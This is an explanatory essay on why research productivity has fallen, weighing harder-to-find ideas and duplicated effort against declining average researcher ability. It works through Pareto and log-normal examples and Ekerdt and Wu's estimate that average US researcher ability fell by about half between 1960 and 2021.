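# Does Adding Researchers Lower Their Average Quality? Returns to Research Effort in Human and AI Research

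## How research effort turns into technological progress

Economists treat technological progress as the product of research, which uses labour much as farming or manufacturing does. Research produces ideas, which are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses this property to link long-run economic growth to the growth of research effort. Over the past century the United States has put far more people and money into research, yet its technology has not advanced any faster. One possible reason is that the people who joined later were, on average, less able researchers than those already at work. If so, the effective labour going into research grew by less than the headcount. Other explanations fit the same facts but lead to different forecasts, both for human research and for research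 by AI systems. A single formula is enough to distinguish these explanations.

### The idea production function

The formula is called the idea production function. It gives the number of new ideas that a society finds in a year:

new ideas per year = χ · A^φ · (q · L)^λ

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) uses this form and writes the labour term q · L as a single symbol.

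A is the stock of ideas already found. Nobody can count ideas directly, so for a whole economy, economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP) instead, which is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. L is the number of researchers and q is their average ability. Their product is effective research labour, so 2,000 researchers of ability 0.5 supply as much as 1,000 researchers of ability 1. The constant χ (chi) covers everything else that affects how productive research is, such as the quality of universities and funders.

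The exponent φ (phi), the knowledge elasticity, describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. When φ is above zero, existing ideas make new ones easier to find. When φ is below zero, they make new ones harder to find, because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones. When φ is zero, existing ideas don't affect how hard new ones are to find.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling effective labour doubles the number of ideas found. If λ is below 1, the number less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

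For example, suppose a society has a stock of 100 ideas and 10,000 researchers of ability 1, and that φ and λ are both 0.5 and χ is 0.002, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The square root of 100 is 10 and the square root of 10,000 is 100, so the society finds 0.002 × 10 × 100 = 2 new ideas in the year, and its technology grows by 2%.

Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If effort is measured by the number of researchers, productivity in this example starts at 2% per 10,000 researchers. The table changes one factor at a time.

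| Change | New ideas per year | Growth of technology | Growth per 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Stock of ideas doubles | 2.83 | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| Number of researchers doubles | 2.83 | 2.83% | 1.41% |
| Average ability halves | 1.41 | 1.41% | 1.41% |

Research productivity falls by 29% in all three cases, so the size of the fall is not enough to identify the cause. The causes are even harder to separate in the historical record, because the stock of ideas and the number of researchers have grown together, and average ability may have fallen too.

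### The measured decline

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurements of research productivity, covering the US economy as a whole and particular industries, products and firms. By its measure, US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Total factor productivity growth has been flat or declining over the same period, so research productivity must have fallen enormously.

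Bloom and colleagues' most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The doubling held for decades, but they found that sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *Is Science Slowing Down?*, Scott Alexander (2018) illustrates this in round numbers, with 1,000 scientists raising transistor density by 35% a year in 1971 and 18,000 needed for the same growth later.

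Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found the same pattern beyond chips, with few exceptions, in crop yields, medicine, company performance and national productivity statistics. Boeing and Hünermund got similar results for firms in China and Germany. Clancy also reports that saving a year of life has taken more and more clinical trials and scientific articles, even as medicine moved through antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy. The medical evidence is useful because it spans several technologies. Falling returns within a single technology would prove little if progress came mostly from new technologies replacing old ones, as cars replaced horses.

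There is also a dispute over whether "harder" should mean that the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain or a smaller absolute gain. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That yearly gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0% as yields rose from about 100 bushels towards 150. Bloom and his co-authors would count this as falling research productivity. Their critics, in Clancy's account, answer that constant effort still produced a constant gain. According to Alexander, Michael Webb, one of the co-authors, defended percentages with the example of a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension. It fits 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million.

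The idea production function makes this argument somewhat less contentious. A constant absolute gain from a constant effort is the case φ = 0. Research productivity, defined with a growth rate, declines as knowledge accumulates whenever φ is below 1, even if old ideas help researchers find new ones. In the second row of the table, for example, the researchers found more ideas than before, but the growth rate still fell. The title of the 2020 paper therefore also covers cases in which easy discoveries have not run out.

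How Bloom and his co-authors count researchers matters more for the question of ability. They divide research spending by a wage instead of using a headcount, and call the result the "effective number of researchers". In Clancy's illustration, an industry has 1,000 effective researchers if it spends $20 million when a scientist earns $20,000, or $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000. The figure is the number of scientists the budget could hire if all of it went on salaries, even though some of it buys equipment.

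Despite its name, this measure does not remove changes in ability, as Ekerdt and Wu (2024) explain in an earlier draft of their article. The national series uses the average earnings of college-educated men as a proxy for researchers' earnings, and average earnings depend partly on average ability. Suppose that 1,000 researchers earn $100,000 each, and that their average ability then halves while pay per unit of ability stays the same. The wage bill falls from $100 million to $50 million, and the average wage falls from $100,000 to $50,000. Dividing the wage bill by the average wage still gives 1,000, although effective research labour has halved. Correcting for ability would require dividing by the wage per unit of ability, which nobody can calculate from average pay without already knowing average ability. The measured decline in research productivity therefore includes any fall in q.

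TFP is also an imperfect measure of technology. Clancy cites work by Dietrich Vollrath that traces part of the slowdown in US TFP growth since 2000 to causes that have little to do with invention, such as a shift in consumer spending towards services. This makes precise conclusions from the national figures less reliable, but it does not affect the results for chips or crops.

### Different causes, different futures

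The formula includes four possible causes of the decline. Ideas may get harder to find as knowledge accumulates (φ well below 1), researchers may increasingly duplicate one another's work (λ below 1), or their average ability may fall as research expands (a declining q). Institutions may also have worsened, which would appear as a falling χ. As examples, Clancy mentions private companies' retreat from basic science and the growing weight of citations in judging scientists.

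If ideas get harder to find, they keep getting harder to find as long as knowledge grows, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, the waste increases with their number. A fall in average ability caused by drawing more of the workforce into research, however, stops when the research share (researchers as a fraction of the labour force) stops rising.

Extra researchers may add less because they duplicate each other's work or because average ability falls. Ekerdt and Wu distinguish these effects by noting that duplication depends on the number of researchers, while the ability effect depends on their share of the labour force. Suppose a country's population doubles while its research share and mix of talents stay the same. It now has twice as many researchers and twice as many gifted ones, so average ability should not change, but twice as many people might be running the same experiment.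 Ekerdt and Wu therefore call the diminishing returns from duplication permanent and those from falling ability transitional.

Alexander used a version of this reasoning against the theory that only a few brilliant people make progress and that everyone who joins later is a careerist. He argued that ancient Greece had perhaps a hundredth of the population of the modern West, and that population growth should have produced proportionally more geniuses, so a shortage of them cannot explain why discoveries have not multiplied to match. Over two thousand years this is a strong argument, at least for the part of the expansion that came from population growth. It is much weaker for the decades since 1960, because the research share of the US labour force roughly tripled in that time, according to Ekerdt and Wu, and average ability can fall when that share rises.

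### Long-run growth

Dividing the idea production function by A turns the number of new ideas into a growth rate:

growth of technology = χ · A^(φ−1) · (q · L)^λ

For growth to hold steady, the right-hand side must hold steady too. With φ below 1, the term A^(φ−1) shrinks as ideas pile up, and effective research labour has to grow fast enough to make up for it. If g is the growth rate of technology, the two forces balance when

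(1 − φ) · g = λ × (growth rate of q · L)

The research share cannot rise for ever, since it cannot pass 100%. Once it settles, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population, at a rate n, and average ability stops changing. That leaves

g = λ · n / (1 − φ)

Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous. Average ability no longer appears in the formula, and Ekerdt and Wu confirm that their full model has the same long-run growth rate with or without sorting by ability. Having less able researchers permanently lowers the *level* of technology, but not its long-run growth rate.

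Paul Romer's 1990 model set φ to 1, where this formula breaks down and a constant number of researchers is enough to sustain constant growth. More researchers would then mean faster growth, which is hard to reconcile with the historical record. Alexander points out that growth was about 2% a year in 1930 and would now be about 50% if it had risen in proportion to the 25-fold increase in researchers.

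The exact value of φ greatly affects growth even when it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, λ is 1 and income per person grows at the same rate as technology. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that, with the population growing at 1% a year, incomes grow by 0.33% a year if φ is −2 and by 2% if φ is 0.5. If two economies differed only in this respect, the ratio of the faster one's income to the slower one's would double every 42 years. Published estimates of φ vary even more. The national figures in the 2020 paper by Bloom and his co-authors imply a φ of about −2.1, while Michael Peters, who studied the resettlement of expelled Germans after the Second World War, arrived at 0.88.

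A mistake about researchers' ability leads to wrong growth forecasts when economists infer φ from past growth, but a disagreement about duplication alone does not change the forecast. Suppose that over some decades the stock of ideas doubles at a steady growth rate while the number of researchers quadruples. An economist who assumes constant ability and no duplication (λ = 1) will infer from the balance condition that φ is −1, and will forecast long-run growth of 0.5% a year when the population grows by 1% a year. One who assumes heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) will infer that φ is 0 and make the same forecast. The forecasts agree because they depend only on the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which appears in forecasts of AI progress as the returns to software research, r.

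Now suppose average ability halved over those decades, so that effective research labour only doubled. The same doubling of knowledge then came from much less additional input. With λ at 1, φ is 0 and the forecast is 1% a year. Both economists had predicted half that rate because they treated a temporary fall in ability as a permanent feature of knowledge.

The same calculation can be done for the United States, where the number of researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017 while TFP growth stayed roughly constant. Assuming that researchers' average quality did not change, Ekerdt and Wu obtain a φ of −0.8, which implies long-run growth of about 0.56% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. In their 2024 draft, they estimate that average ability fell by about half. After accounting for that fall, they find that long-run growth would be 1.85 times as high, or a little over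 1% a year.

Even with this correction, past growth rates need not continue. While the research share was rising, the number of researchers grew faster than the population, which raised growth above its long-run rate. Falling ability partly offset this. Both effects end when the share levels off. Jones lists rising research intensity, rising education and better allocation of talent among the reasons US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than fifty years, and concludes that growth at the technological frontier could slow markedly.

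## Why a larger research workforce can have a lower average ability

The higher forecast for US growth depends on average ability having fallen as research took in a larger share of the workforce. Average ability could fall because people differ in how good they are at research, and the most able tend to enter first. To employ more researchers, a society must lower the threshold, the level of ability at which somebody becomes a researcher. The people who enter at the new threshold are the marginal researchers, and they lower the average whenever they are less able than the average existing researcher.

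If a hundred researchers have an average ability of 10, they supply 1,000 units of effective labour. A newcomer of ability 4 raises the total to 1,004 and lowers the average to 9.94. The gain is 4 units, but a forecaster who counts only the number of researchers would expect 10. A newcomer of ability 12 would have raised both the total and the average. The average can keep falling even if every newcomer is equally able. If a thousand people of ability 4 join the original hundred, the average drops to about 4.5.

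In the appendix to their article, Ekerdt and Wu calculate how fast average ability changes, measuring ability in logarithms. The rate is the product of three quantities: how fast the threshold falls, the number of people at the threshold relative to the number above it, and the gap between the threshold and the average.

### Machlup's supply of inventors

In *The Supply of Inventors and Inventions*, the economist Fritz Machlup (1962) asked how many more inventions a society would get if it spent more on inventors' pay. He found four points at which the gain could shrink. A larger pay budget buys less than proportionally more inventors, because pay per head has to rise to attract them. More inventors supply less than proportionally more "inventive labor capacity", his term for inventive labour adjusted for quality. More capacity may yield less than proportionally more inventions, because beyond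 some point several people solve the same problem at about the same time. Finally, firms use a smaller fraction of inventions when they have more to choose from. Machlup considered the four losses independent and warned that they "may add up with a vengeance". If each step passed on 80% of a small increase, 10% more spending would produce only about 4% more inventions in use.

The second of these losses is the fall in average ability, q, and the third is duplication (λ below 1). Machlup separated them by defining the third for labour of standard quality, so that a weaker recruit counts as less capacity before duplication is considered. He doubted that anyone could measure the correction for quality. He wrote that equating five hours of an ordinary inventor's time with one hour of Edison's "would sound preposterous", though he thought such conversions helpful in abstract argument. Jacob Schmookler,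 an economist who commented on the essay in the same volume, wanted numerical estimates of Machlup's curves.

Machlup expected weaker recruits mainly because people usually like doing what they are good at. Someone who would rather teach, and who enters a laboratory only for a much higher salary, is probably a worse inventor than a compulsive tinkerer who would have worked for less. The number of trained people is also limited, so a large enough expansion has to take in less qualified ones. At some point, higher pay might attract few people other than assistants. They free some of the leading inventors' time, but thousands of hours of assistants' work might add only hundreds of hours of real invention.

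### How far the average falls

Machlup's argument gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on how unequal ability is among the ablest people. The simplest case to calculate is the Pareto distribution, which economists often use for large fortunes. If ability follows it, the fraction of the workforce with ability above some level x is

fraction above x = (m / x)^a

Here m is the lowest ability anyone has, and a is the tail index. The lower the index, the more unequal ability is. With an index of 2, one person in a hundred is at least ten times as able as the least able person, compared with one in a thousand with an index of 3.

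Suppose that the ablest share s of the workforce does research. The threshold is then the ability that exactly this share exceeds. Setting the fraction above equal to s and solving for x gives

threshold = m · s^(−1/a)

In a Pareto distribution, the average ability of everyone above a threshold is always the same multiple of that threshold, a/(a − 1), provided that a is greater than 1. Average ability is therefore proportional to s^(−1/a) as well:

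q = a/(a − 1) · m · s^(−1/a)

The number of researchers is s times the workforce N. Multiplying it by q gives effective research labour:

effective research labour ∝ N · s^(1 − 1/a)

With an index of 2, doubling the research share multiplies average ability by 2^(−1/2), or 0.71. Twice as many researchers at 71% of the former average ability supply 41% more effective labour. The gain is 26% if the index is 1.5 and 59% if it is 3. The US research share has roughly tripled since 1960, which by the same formula would have lowered average ability by 52% for an index of 1.5, 42% for 2 and 31% for 3.

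Ability may instead be log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ (sigma), then measures inequality. If σ is 1, somebody one standard deviation above the middle of the distribution is 2.7 times as able as the person in the middle. If it is 0.5, the ratio is 1.6. The formula for effective labour becomes

effective research labour ∝ N · Φ(σ − z)

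where z is the number of standard deviations between the middle and the threshold, and Φ (capital phi) gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point. The ablest 1% begin 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, and the ablest 2% begin at 2.05. For σ = 1, Φ(−1.33) is 0.092 and Φ(−1.05) is 0.146, so doubling the share raises effective labour by 58%.

The table compares the two distributions when the research share grows from 1% to 2% and the size of the workforce stays the same.

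| Distribution of ability | Ability of the marginal researcher at 1%, relative to the average | Change in average ability | Change in effective labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 33% | −37% | +26% |
| Pareto, index 2 | 50% | −29% | +41% |
| Pareto, index 3 | 67% | −21% | +59% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 67% | −21% | +58% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 83% | −11% | +77% |

Expanding a workforce lowers its average ability less when the distribution of ability has a thin tail, because the people just above the entry threshold are then nearly as able as the rest of the group. For example, if men's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest 1% are above 191 cm and average about 194 cm. If a club for the tallest 1% expanded to admit the tallest 2%, its average height would fall by less than 2 cm. If ability instead follows a Pareto distribution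 with an index of 1.5, a few extreme members account for much of the group's average, and a person at the threshold has only a third of the average ability.

Under the Pareto distribution, the ratio of marginal to average ability is the same at every threshold, so each doubling of the research share lowers average ability by the same percentage. Under the log-normal, the percentage drop gets larger as the share grows. With σ = 1, going from 1% to 2% of the workforce raises effective labour by almost the same amount as under a Pareto distribution with an index of 3. Going from 10% to 20% would raise it by only 45%, compared with 59% under the Pareto. The two distributions can therefore both fit the data well at today's research share but give different forecasts for a much larger one.

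### Lotka, Price and the square root

The oldest evidence on the shape of the tail comes from counts of publications. Alfred Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, counted the entries for each of the 6,891 authors whose names began with A or B in an index to the chemical literature of 1907 to 1916. He did the same for 1,325 names in a short history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions. In both sources, the number of people with n entries was roughly proportional to 1/n², so about one-quarter as many people had two entries as had one, and about one-ninth as many had three. Nearly 60% of the people in each source had a single entry, and the most prolific chemist had 346.

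If the number of people with exactly n papers is proportional to 1/n², the number with more than n is roughly proportional to 1/n, which is a Pareto tail with an index of 1. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used this version in his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), according to the encyclopedia entry *Price, Derek John Desolla*. At an index of 1, the exponent 1 − 1/a reaches zero and the Pareto average is infinite, so the formula no longer applies exactly. For a finite population, we can instead find total output by adding up each author's papers. Among N authors, the one ranked i-th has about N/i papers. With a million authors, expanding the research workforce from the top 1% to the top 2% would raise total output by only 7%.

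The same addition explains Price's best-known rule, that the top √N authors write about half of all papers. The top k authors together write roughly N × ln k papers, and ln √N is half of ln N. Price (1965) stated the rule in this form in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, with an example in which 1,000 out of a million scientists produce half of the literature. He guessed that those 1,000 produce 70% to 80% of the important literature.

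From such patterns Price concluded that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the number of all scientists, so doubling the good ones takes four times as many scientists. He estimated that science as a whole doubled every 10 to 15 years and really good science every 20, according to a June 1963 review of the book in The New York Review of Books. Price also found that the cost of research rose as the square of the number of scientists. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. According to the review, that was more than twice the US gross national product.

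These counts are weak evidence about ability. Lotka partly recognised this, warning that curves of this shape occur in many unrelated phenomena and that one can infer almost nothing about their cause from the shape alone. For instance, if a researcher with more papers finds it easier to publish the next one, a few people will end up with most of the papers even if everyone started equally able. Price also noted that most authors who have published only one or two papers never publish again. Some of them may have been poor researchers, but others may have taken a different job.

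The exact shape of the distribution is also uncertain. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) criticise Lotka for fitting a straight line to logarithms, a method that statisticians now consider unreliable, and for leaving most of the top of his data out of the fit. The top of the distribution matters most for dilution. Price thought that log-normal, exponential and inverse-square curves all fitted about equally well over the ranges anyone had studied. Publication counts are therefore not enough to determine which row of the table is closest to reality, and they are not a good reason to adopt an index as low as 1.

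### Share of the workforce against number of researchers

The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) explains a further problem with Price's rule by pooling identical groups. Suppose that ten identical countries each have 10,000 scientists, and that the top 100 in each country write half of its papers. Then the top 1,000 of all 100,000 scientists write half of the combined papers. Under Price's rule, the top 316 (the square root of 100,000) should write half, so the rule cannot hold both for each country and for all ten together. The addition behind the rule has the same problem, because it gives the leading author among N authors about N papers, and the leader of a field ten times as large would have to write ten times as many.

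The rule fails because it makes the number of good scientists depend on the total number of scientists, when dilution depends on the share of the population doing research. Population growth alone does not change the ability threshold for research. Doubling the population N in the Pareto formula therefore doubles effective labour for any index a, while doubling the research share s multiplies it by 2^(1 − 1/a). Machlup made the same point in a footnote, where he said that economists have to draw the supply curve for any occupation in percentage shares when the labour force is growing.

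A numerical example shows how falling average ability differs from duplication. In one country, ability has a Pareto index of 2 and nobody duplicates work. In another, everyone is equally able and λ is 0.5. Both start with the same stock of ideas and the same output of new ideas.

| Change | Diluted ability only (index 2, λ = 1) | Duplication only (equal ability, λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Research share doubles, population constant | 1.41 times as many new ideas | 1.41 times |
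| Population doubles, research share constant | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| Both double | 2.83 times | 2 times |

An economist who observed only the first change could not tell the two countries apart. Another way to distinguish them is to look at pay. Ekerdt and Wu point out that a change in who does research alters the spread of researchers' earnings, but duplication does not.

Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, tested Price's claim on American physics. They counted the new assistant professors whom PhD-granting departments appointed each year from 1963 to 1975. The number rose sharply and then fell sharply, but the proportion of each cohort whose published work was cited at least once within three years of appointment stayed roughly constant. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute to the field rises in proportion to the number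 who enter.

This result is also evidence against dilution, because hiring changed much faster than the population did, so physics was taking a larger and then a smaller share of the available talent. But a single citation in three years only separates people who contributed something from people who contributed nothing visible, and average ability could fall considerably without many people falling below that threshold.

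### Comparative advantage

All of these calculations assume that the ablest researchers enter first. In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy described a model of occupational choice in which they may not. People in a Roy model choose the work that rewards them best, given their abilities and what each kind of work pays. Somebody who is excellent at research may be even better at something else and choose that first. Early entry into research therefore depends on comparative advantage, meaning ability at research relative to ability at other work, rather than absolute advantage, meaning ability at research itself.

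In the following example, four people can work in either research or finance. Research pays people in proportion to their research ability, and each person joins once the rate per unit of ability is high enough for research to pay them more than finance.

| Person | Research ability | Salary in finance | Pay per unit of ability at which the person joins research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
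| Ben | 3 | $200,000 | $67,000 |
| Cora | 4 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Dev | 6 | $1,000,000 | $167,000 |

As pay rises, Ann enters first, then Ben, Cora and Dev. The average ability of researchers rises from 2 to 2.5, then 3, then 3.75, because the most able potential recruits have the most to give up and so enter last.

Now suppose that all four could earn $300,000 in finance. Dev would be the first to choose research and Ann the last, and the average would fall from 6 to 5, then 4.33, then 3.75. Their research abilities are the same in both cases, but their alternatives have changed.

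For log-normal abilities, the condition for a fall is simple. Write σ_R for the spread of research ability, σ_H for the spread of ability at other work, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between the two, all measured in logarithms. Expansion lowers the average ability of researchers if

ρ < σ_R / σ_H

If research ability is more unequal than ability at other work, expansion nearly always lowers the average, because the correlation between the two abilities cannot exceed 1. The average can rise only if ability at other work is more unequal and people who are good at one are also good at the other, as in the first example. Economists call the usual case, where the average falls, positive selection because the people who choose research are better at it than the people who would enter next.

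Machlup knew of apparent counterexamples, university scientists whom companies had "bribed" into industrial research and who turned out to be better inventors than the veterans there. In Roy's terms, they had stayed out of industry because academic life suited them even better. Machlup doubted that these cases proved much. The scientists might be exceptions, and some had already been doing more fundamental inventive work, so their move added nobody to research as a whole. Others had responded to an appeal in a national emergency rather than an offer of money. He also noted that companies run out of such recruits once they have hired the professors who are willing to leave.

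Ekerdt and Wu add a second choice to Roy's model, because most researchers need a degree. In their model, a person first decides whether to go to college and then, as a graduate, whether to do research or other skilled work. Research can grow because more graduates choose it or because more people become graduates, and the marginal person differs in each case. A graduate undecided between research and banking may be a very good researcher, but someone undecided between college and a job that needs no degree may be weaker at every kind of graduate work. So the average ability of researchers can fall even while research attracts a shrinking fraction of graduates, as it did in the United States after 1960.

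### Imperfect sorting

People may also choose a field badly, or for reasons that have little to do with ability. Machlup suggested that because students pick a subject before they know what they are good at, better pay might attract young people who are no less gifted than those who would have chosen science anyway. He accepted this for a moderate number of recruits but not for an unlimited one, since training cannot fully replace innate ability.

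The log-normal case allows a calculation of how much imperfect sorting matters. Suppose that entry into research depends on a score, such as an examination result, whose correlation with the logarithm of ability is ρ. In the formula for effective labour, ρσ then takes the place of σ:

effective research labour ∝ N · Φ(ρσ − z)

Halving the correlation therefore has the same effect on dilution as halving the inequality of ability. The next table gives average ability as a multiple of the median ability in the workforce, for σ = 1.

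| Correlation between score and ability | Average ability, 1% in research | Average ability, 2% in research | Change in average | Change in effective labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect sorting) | 15.2 | 12.0 | −21% | +58% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 | −11% | +77% |
| 0 (entry at random) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0% | +100% |

If people enter research at random, expansion does not lower average ability, because new recruits are on average as able as existing researchers. Poor sorting weakens dilution because it leaves many of the ablest people outside research, where they can still be recruited later. But it also reduces effective research labour. At a research share of 1%, a society with perfect sorting has almost three times as much effective research labour as one with a correlation of 0.5, and it still has well over twice as much after both double their share.

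Stricter selection can sometimes lower the average skill of those who pass. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated industries of 50 firms, half of which began with high skill, worth one point, and half with none. A firm's performance was its skill plus a random amount of luck that never changed. Each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the proportion of highly skilled firms kept rising. But when luck had a very long tail, making extreme good or bad luck fairly common, the proportion rose at first and then fell back towards one-half.

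Extreme success is poor evidence of skill when extreme luck is common. In the long-tailed distribution that Denrell and his colleagues used, a firm that performs at a level of 2 is two and a half times as likely to have high skill as low skill. At a level of 50, the odds are almost even, because luck of 50 is nearly as probable as luck of 49. The same could be true of a research system that admitted only people with the most spectacular records, so relaxing its standards somewhat might raise average ability.

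The effect requires luck that lasts. When Denrell and his colleagues drew new luck for each firm in every period, selection kept improving average skill even with the long tail, because a firm had to pass many separate tests. Research falls between these two cases, since each new project is partly a fresh test but an early success can help a researcher win jobs and grants for years. Lotka's counts show that scientific records have a long tail, but we can't tell from them how much of it comes from ability and how much from lasting luck.

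## The estimate that average researcher ability in the United States has halved

Publication records mix ability with luck, so Ekerdt and Wu studied researchers' pay instead. They estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021 because of changes in who does research. When they repeated the estimate on 1,000 random resamples of their data, 95% of the results lay between roughly 50% and 56%.

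That range accounts only for chance variation in who answered the surveys, and the estimate has changed by more than that between versions of the paper. Ekerdt and Wu put the fall in average researcher ability between 1960 and 2017 at about 60% in May 2024, then lowered the estimate to 48.9% in November 2024.

### Counting researchers

Job titles don't reliably show who does research, because one chemist may run experiments while another manages a sales team. The National Survey of College Graduates, which the US National Science Foundation has run about every two years since 1993, asks people what their main work activity is. Ekerdt and Wu count graduates as researchers if they answer "research" or "development" and work in science, engineering or a related occupation, such as technician. In a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40% of graduates meet this definition.

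The survey starts too late to show the expansion since 1960. Together, the census and the American Community Survey, an annual survey of about 1% of the population, cover the whole period, but they record occupations rather than work activities. Ekerdt and Wu therefore estimated the number of researchers in each occupation by multiplying the census count of graduates in that occupation by the fraction who do research, taken from the graduate survey. If 60% of graduate chemists do research and the census counts 50,000 graduate chemists, the estimate is 30,000 researchers in chemistry.

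This method assumes that the fraction of researchers within an occupation is stable. Ekerdt and Wu found that it barely changed between 2003 and 2021, and two other ways of filling in the earlier years produced similar trends. The survey cannot confirm the assumption for the decades before 1993.

The November 2024 draft gives these shares:

| | 1960 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates as a share of the labour force | 10.5% | 37.0% |
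| Researchers as a share of graduates | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Researchers as a share of the labour force | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The research share of the labour force rose 2.3-fold, even though graduates were less likely to be researchers in 2017 than in 1960. The final version has higher research shares, with figures for separate demographic groups that add up to about 0.8% in 1960 and 2.2% in 2021, nearly a tripling. Ekerdt and Wu found a similar pattern across 18 OECD members, where the research share of the population doubled between 1980 and 2010 while the share among graduates fell by about a fifth.

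### College first, then research

In Ekerdt and Wu's two-step model, general ability raises a graduate's pay in every graduate job. Each person also has some ability that is useful only in research and some that is useful only in other graduate work. In logarithms, these parts add up:

log pay in research = log pay rate in research + general ability + research-specific ability

log pay in other graduate work = log pay rate there + general ability + ability specific to that work

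In this model, people without degrees all have the same ability. People go to college if they expect the gain to exceed the cost. The gain grows with general ability, so the people with the most general ability enrol first. Graduates then choose research if it offers them more than other work, counting pay and non-monetary rewards such as enjoying science. General ability has the same effect on both options, so it cancels out when graduates compare them.

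Ekerdt and Wu assume that every kind of ability follows a log-normal distribution that stayed the same throughout the period, and that general ability is independent of the two specific abilities. In their model, pay rates, the cost of college and non-monetary rewards can change, but average ability changes only because people respond by choosing differently. The estimate therefore leaves out any improvement in schools or scientific training. Researchers in 2021 may have been better at their work than those of 1960, even if they were less highly selected.

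### What pay reveals about ability

Nobody observes these abilities directly, so Ekerdt and Wu searched for the distributions that make a simulated workforce resemble the real one. They matched the shares of people in college and research exactly, and came as close as they could to several earnings statistics, four of which matter most for selection.

| Statistic, in log earnings | Data | Model |
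|---|---|---|
| Rise in the variance of researchers' earnings, 1960–2017 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
| Rise in the variance of other graduates' earnings, 1960–2017 | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| Earnings of people about to leave research, compared with those who stayed | −0.080 | −0.079 |
| Earnings of graduates about to enter research, compared with those who stayed in other work | +0.180 | +0.172 |

The estimate of how unequal general ability is depends mostly on the rise in variance. When college expands, it takes in people below the old threshold, and the further they fall below the existing graduates, the more the range of ability among graduates widens.

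Let σ_C be the standard deviation of log general ability in the whole workforce. If log ability follows a bell curve, its variance among graduates is 0.172 × σ_C² when the top 10.5% have degrees and 0.297 × σ_C² when the top 37% do. Expansion therefore raises the variance by 0.125 × σ_C². To match the rise of a little over 0.2 in the variance of log earnings, σ_C has to be about 1.3. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is 1.335, which means that a worker one standard deviation above the median has 3.8 times the median worker's ability.

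The earnings of people who change careers show how graduates choose between research and other work. Between 2013 and 2015, 23.8% of the researchers in the survey left research, changing both their main activity and their occupation. Ekerdt and Wu assume that people who switch were nearly indifferent between the two careers, so those who left were marginal researchers. They earned about 8% less than the researchers who stayed, so the marginal researcher appears less able than the average one. By contrast, graduates who moved into research had earned about 20% more than those who stayed in other work.

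The model can reproduce both gaps only if research-specific ability varies more than ability at other work and the two are positively correlated. The estimated standard deviations are 0.258 for research and 0.210 for other work, and the correlation is 0.961. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1.23, well above the correlation, so the Roy model's condition for positive selection into research holds. Taking a larger fraction of graduates into research would therefore lower researchers' average ability.

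Ekerdt and Wu found the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, a separate household survey. This survey does not record work activity, so they compared people moving into and out of science and engineering occupations. Those who left earned about 15% less than those who stayed, and those who entered earned about 22% more than those who stayed in other occupations. But some of these movers may not be marginal in Ekerdt and Wu's sense. A graduate who moves into research has probably already worked in a technical job, and such jobs tend to pay more than teaching or social work.

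### Why more graduates mean less able researchers

General ability cancels out when graduates choose a career, so researchers have the same average general ability as other graduates. As college becomes less selective, researchers' average general ability falls too, whatever fraction of graduates become researchers. Graduates were the top 10.5% of the workforce by general ability in 1960 and the top 37% in 2017. With a σ_C of 1.335, the log-normal formula gives a 55% fall in their average general ability.

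The falling share of graduates who enter research has the opposite effect. In 1960, the 5.6% of graduates with the strongest comparative advantage in research became researchers, but in 2017 only the top 3.7% did. This raised average research-specific ability by only about 3%, because people differ much less in this ability than in general ability. Together the two changes lower researchers' average ability by 54%, which is somewhat more than the 48.9% that Ekerdt and Wu report alongside these parameters and close to their final estimate.

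The fall would be much smaller if research simply recruited from the top of a single ranking of the workforce:

| How research recruits | σ of general ability | Change in average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest 0.6% of the workforce, then ablest 1.4% | 1 | −24% |
| Ablest 0.6% of the workforce, then ablest 1.4% | 1.335 | −30% |
| College and then research, as in Ekerdt and Wu's model | 1.335 | −54% |

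If people are ranked on a single scale of ability, the most able always become researchers, no matter how many others go to college. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, researchers come from the whole range of general ability among graduates, and that range has widened a lot.

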